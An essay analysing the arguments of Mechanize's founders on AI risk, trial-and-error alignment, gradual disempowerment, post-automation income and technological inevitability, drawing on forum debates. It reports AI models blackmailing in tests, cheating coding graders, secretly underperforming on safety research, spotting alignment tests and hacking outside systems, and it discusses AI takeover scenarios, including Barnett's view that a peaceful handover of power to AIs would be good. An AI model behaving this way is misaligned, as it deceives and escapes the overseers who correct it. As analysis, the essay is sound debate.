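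Yudkowsky and Soares list some troubling behaviour by AI models, such as blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and, in the case of the chatbot Grok, praising Hitler. Mechanize's founders say all of this behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien.

The founders also reject an analogy between AI training and evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who want things like ice cream. In their view, this happened because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI, directly adjusts every internal number in the model. They argue that this makes it more like learning in a brain, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

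In one of several strong replies under the EA Forum copy of the essay, a commenter argued that developers can adjust every number in a model but do not know what each should be. In practice, they choose a simple measure of success and an update rule, which together contain little enough information to fit easily into a genome, and see what works. A LessWrong commenter made the related point that many different sets of values fit the same training data, however finely the training adjusts the model. Mechanize's own products have this problem on a small scale, because a grader rewards code that cheats its tests as well as code that does the task.

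Another EA Forum commenter, Tristan, thought the dispute over alien preferences missed the point, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. Bouchard correctly answered that this was a different argument from the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but that doesn't help Mechanize much. The company's critics need only one sound argument for danger, and Bouchard agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute the AI safety community as a whole.

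The complaint about testability drew a more mixed response. One commenter argued that logical arguments have to count because some dangers would appear only in very capable systems. The same commenter said that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. But a LessWrong commenter who broadly agreed with the founders doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would change their minds even if none of their examples had happened. Another forum member argued that predicting AI would exploit badly designed rewards was no great success for the pair's theory, because researchers had seen this as early as 1998, when a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its target instead of reaching it.

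Much of the forum discussion was about money instead. Barnett accepted that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but pointed to his long public record of scepticism and said he had no plan to start a company until shortly before Mechanize. That is decent evidence that he is sincere but has no bearing on whether he is right.

### Can developers make AI safe by trial and error?

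The essay's most relevant argument against the charge is that developers can learn to control AI through trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers get only one try, because the methods that control weak AI must work at once on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. The founders see no sharp line between weak AI and AI that strong. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, yet cannot take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and correct faults. As evidence, they say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

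A LessWrong commenter granted that developers learn a little from each model, but argued that even a gradual approach has a last step they cannot test in advance. At some point an AI will really be able to disempower people for the first time, and no earlier model can show what it will do. Another commenter imagined an AI that considers rebelling only if it is certain that nobody is testing it and that it would succeed. Such an AI would pass every earlier check, and developers might then trust it to help align its successors.

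The founders' argument works only if faults show up while they are still harmless and developers notice and fix them in time. Some recent evidence supports the argument. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment described models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. As the founders would predict, this serious fault came to light before it caused a catastrophe.

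Other findings are less encouraging. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause. An earlier model had shown almost no such tendency. That month Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, compared 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often this is because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test.

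METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report bears most directly on the one-try argument. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of that July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the good record so far is weak evidence that stronger models will be safe, as the founders' critics had argued.

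None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, and the founders are right that Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more certainty than the evidence supports. But trial and error takes time, and the founders want to reach full automation as soon as possible. If developers need months to find out why a model misbehaves, a faster schedule means they train its successor before they know. Even Kaplan, who helps build such models as Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that uncertainty about alignment is a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight.

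## Would automating all work take power away from people, and could it be avoided?

Mechanize's critics also fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control without any AI rebelling. When the founders announced the company, Jan Kulveit wrote that automating the economy as soon as possible, with no sensible solution to this problem, was as unwise as rushing to superintelligence with no plan for alignment. Mowshowitz reprinted the post. Kulveit and five colleagues had published a detailed paper on the danger three months before the announcement.

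### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue in six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them partly on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because none of the three can run without human work and thought.
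3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence shrink.
4. Companies and governments already profit from some things that harm people, and AI may help them do more of those things.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, a company can spend its AI profits on lobbying for laws that raise its profits further.
6. If people lose influence everywhere at once, they can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

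The clearest case is the power people have over their government. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so they can resist if it treats them badly. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue and machines did the office work and the fighting, a government could ignore strikes and do without the soldiers. Elections might continue, but voters would have few ways to make a government respect the results.

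One LessWrong commenter thought that ordinary people's power depends more on their role as soldiers than as workers. The commenter wrote that rulers needed ordinary people's labour for most of history but still treated them badly, and began to treat them better only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile. If so, AI weapons are a bigger threat to that power than office software. Kulveit replied that rulers can use one kind of power to gain another, since a state that does not depend on its people's taxes can hire mercenaries to control them.

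A commenter on the EA Forum argued that once a person's labour is worthless but their land is not, others lose one of the main reasons to trade with them instead of robbing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer's land is worth $100,000, and that the farmer's work would let a powerful neighbour gain $100,000 from trade over the years. Seizing the land would cost the neighbour $60,000 in fighting and end the trade. The neighbour gains $100,000 by trading and only $40,000 by seizing, so the farmer is safe. If machines make the farmer's work worthless, the neighbour gains nothing by trading but still gains $40,000 by seizing the land.

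Courts and police can make the land not worth seizing, but then the farmer's safety depends on who controls the courts and police. In the podcast interview, Besiroglu and Erdil compared an AI takeover to an American invasion of Guatemala, which would bring the United States little. Mowshowitz asked why AIs that already held nearly all resources would leave people the rest.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to set off major social conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that events will follow the six steps smoothly, but it does little to help Mechanize's case, because people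 can resist most effectively while they still have work to withhold.

### What would people live on?

The founders agree that full automation will make wages collapse. According to Mowshowitz, Erdil expects wages to rise at first and fall later, by which time people can live on capital they own. Three months before Mechanize launched, Barnett had explained in a newsletter for Epoch why wages would fall.

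In a competitive market, a wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to the textbook formula for output from technology (A), labour (L) and capital (K):

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where W stands for land and other resources that nobody can make more of. The wage is then

a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

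Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 percent. But AI workers can also build factories and do research. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages only halve, and doubling A would restore them. Barnett therefore thought wages could stay high or rise for many years after AGI. He expected them to fall eventually because technology has physical limits, while AIs could go on multiplying on a fixed amount of land and energy.

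In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starve and the survivors are paid more as labor becomes scarce. AI removes this floor, because wages can then fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett estimated a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stressed that this was a forecast about wages, and that people could still live well on other income.

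*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the founders' fullest account of how people could have an income without wages. They argue that most families in rich countries own assets such as a pension fund or a house, and that in a far richer world even a small holding might be enough to live on. Governments would support everyone else. The founders note that public social spending in developed countries has grown from single digits to between 15 and 35 percent of GDP in about a century. They also compare future workers to the children whom machines freed from farm and factory work. In a LessWrong comment, Barnett listed other possible sources of income, including charity, family support, and jobs such as childcare in which customers may prefer a human.

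The founders' model for this future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost around $40 trillion, or roughly three quarters of federal revenue in that scenario. Social Security spending now equals about 30 percent of federal revenue, so even with that growth, voters would have to win a much larger share to receive such payments.

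The founders argue that the rich have little political power, or they would have abolished progressive taxation long ago. But all of this redistribution happened while states and employers needed workers, so it cannot show what would happen if they no longer did. The comparison with children who stopped working has the same weakness, because those children had parents who still earned wages and could vote, and governments had reason to school them as future workers.

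Qatar is also a favourable example. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago notes that most countries that live on oil or minerals treat their people badly, and that the exceptions tend to have citizens who can credibly threaten the state. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds personal AI models, and co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could remove the reasons to invest in people. He adds that the founders left out a caveat from Barnett's newsletter, that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Mowshowitz had made a similar objection to Erdil, writing that property rights have never been secure in the long run and would be even less secure for people whom AIs had far surpassed.

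The Qatar comparison also conflicts with one of Barnett's own proposals. Qatari citizens are rich partly because migrants have few rights and no claim on the state's income. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes legal freedoms for AIs, arguing that AIs have less reason to deceive people if they can pursue their goals openly. If AIs keep their wages, much of the new wealth goes to them, and people receive only what they can tax or earn from property.

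Ordinary savers may also not own the capital that gains most from automation. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an American retirement account cannot directly buy shares in a private AI company such as xAI, while the sultan of Oman can. He argues that under full automation, essentially only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. He also expects poor countries to lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with underused labour. Mechanize's founders admit that people with almost no capital might "perhaps even starve", but call the risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", where a minority of the world's people live.

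Even a generous income would not prevent every kind of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off but control less and less. *Life after work* deals almost entirely with absolute disempowerment. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that a basic income gives citizens very limited control of the capital that pays for it. Welfare also makes people dependent on the state at a time when the state is ceasing to need them.

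Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, takes a middle position, which is probably the most plausible one. He notes that welfare kept growing even after armies became smaller and more technical and rulers had less need of mass support, so he expects institutions to cope well at first. But he thinks voters accept redistribution partly because most of them work and can imagine losing their jobs. Once a few owners have nothing in common with everyone else, they may start to resent even small payments, and people without leverage could not restore those payments if they were cut. As evidence, he cites the United States' cuts to foreign aid, which cost the country little and greatly helped recipients who had no means of defending it.

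Data on jobs cannot yet settle any of this. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Even clear job losses would be weak evidence about full automation, because people who lose work to AI today can still look for work that AI cannot do.

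### Kulveit and Barnett on LessWrong

Kulveit and Barnett argued with each other after the founders published *The future of AI is already written*. Kulveit called the essay an example of the thinking that results when "smart people do evil things" and look for justifications. He complained that it promised medical cures without explaining what role people would have in an automated economy. He guessed that people who stake their careers, fortunes and status on making human labour worthless will try hard not to see that they have a choice.

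Another commenter objected that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit replied with a 2023 comment in which Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to end badly. In that scenario, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hand over the real power while keeping their titles. The AIs obey at first, but their values drift and they eventually decide to stop listening, resulting in "human disempowerment or extinction".

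In 2023, Barnett called this outcome somewhat likely and very bad, and wrote that he was not sure what to do about it. He put its probability below 50%, mainly because it involved no great deception, so people could use AI to see it coming and find ways to prevent it. Kulveit thought this history supported his accusation, because Barnett had once known a reason the outcome was avoidable and had now co-written an essay about inevitability that left it out.

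Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit supposed. He still largely agreed with the old comment and regretted only his use of the word "disempowerment", which covered two different outcomes. He thought it would be bad if AIs took power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, if people willingly transferred power to them through legal and economic processes, and he hoped his work would help bring about such a transfer. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, in which he had already written that a peaceful AI takeover would be good.

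Barnett's other writing from before the launch supports him. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expected AIs with goals unlike ours to campaign for legal rights instead of overthrowing governments. In January 2025, under Kulveit's EA Forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compared humanity's possible decline to that of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people regret. So Kulveit is probably wrong that Barnett came to favour a peaceful transfer of power because of Mechanize. But Barnett did not explain in his reply why the essay left out his reason for thinking people could prevent the bad outcome.

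His distinction also fits the 2023 scenario badly. In that scenario, people hand over power peacefully, which leaves them unable to resist when the AIs later stop obeying. The aristocracy is not a close parallel either, since aristocrats lost their rank to other people, in societies where their grandchildren could still vote and work.

A commenter tested the distinction with a lawful scenario. AIs buy up farmland for other uses, and within months or years large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Each farmer sells willingly, but the people who need the food have no part in the sale. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, whether or not they used force. But he thought this very unlikely, because automation would create enough wealth to provide for everyone easily.

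With that answer, he accepted that a peaceful and legal process can still be a disaster. His defence therefore depends on his forecast that people will have enough income, not on the difference between force and consent. Barnett himself had described in his newsletter how a large enough population of AIs could bid up the price of land until people could not afford food on their wages, though he placed this in the distant future. Others have since proposed the legal rights that would allow it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi (presumably the one who now runs Mechanize) argued that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, refuse tasks and own property, including land, though he did not think the AIs of that time qualified.

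In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies had a similar argument in public. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes that distinction hard to maintain, because a government that hands over its tax office, courts and army one task at a time may end up letting AI govern without ever having decided to.

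### Is full automation inevitable?

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream, but it will still reach the valley floor. The essay argues that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies, that nobody can hold back a technology with large advantages, that full automation will therefore come, and that it will be good.

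To support the first claim, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Another example is the Spanish and the Aztecs, who had developed separately from each other for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

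Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. Historians often explain this by a lack of suitable animals, but people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas, which they used to carry loads but not to pull carts. The example shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries. It is weaker evidence that rivals in close contact would pass up a large advantage, because Mesoamericans had no contact with Europeans, who used wheeled vehicles, until the Europeans invaded.

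The founders accept that governments restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could be used instead. They argue that nuclear weapons have no substitute, and that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They treat human cloning as a real exception but a weak one, because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

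LessWrong commenters answered that the world now has fewer nuclear weapons than at the Cold War peak and has avoided using them, so people can steer technology to some extent. One recalled that China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries despite enormous demand. Another thought it might be very useful to delay superintelligence for a generation, if people could, as they have with cloning. Drago objects that no example could disprove the founders' rule, because they can always say that a technology people held back offered no decisive advantage. The founders make much the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares.

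To support the third claim, the founders argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The founders expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that help them, and they expect countries that refuse such machines to fall behind.

Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it was competitive, and growing production made it cheap enough to rival fossil fuels. He wants the same for AI that assists people, including models that each work for one person. But solar power won customers because it became cheap, and AI that needs a human partner would have to stay competitive with AI that does not. Writing in 2025, Drago could cite the weakness of AI agents as an advantage for human-assisted work. Agents can now complete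 software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of his case is now weaker. He admits he cannot guarantee success.

Kulveit hopes for better coordination instead. He concedes that humanity does not coordinate very well today, but thinks it is slowly improving, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to build. A commenter replied that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50, and that Kulveit had not said what his "coordination technology" would be. This is a serious weakness in Kulveit's answer if the aim is to prevent full automation for good.

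Delaying full automation would take much less coordination than preventing it. One commenter wrote that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, and that the difference matters to the passengers. Another compared the end of British rule in Canada, Australia and India. Independence was probably coming to all three, but Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

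The founders accept that people can delay a technology, and they describe the choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. Inevitability therefore cannot justify hurrying, which leaves only the fourth claim. The founders give that claim two paragraphs, mostly about wealth, medicine and greater happiness, and do not discuss what people could do with more time. Leicht would use the time to build institutions that protect people who no longer have work to bargain with, and Drago would use it to develop tools for workers while they can still afford them.
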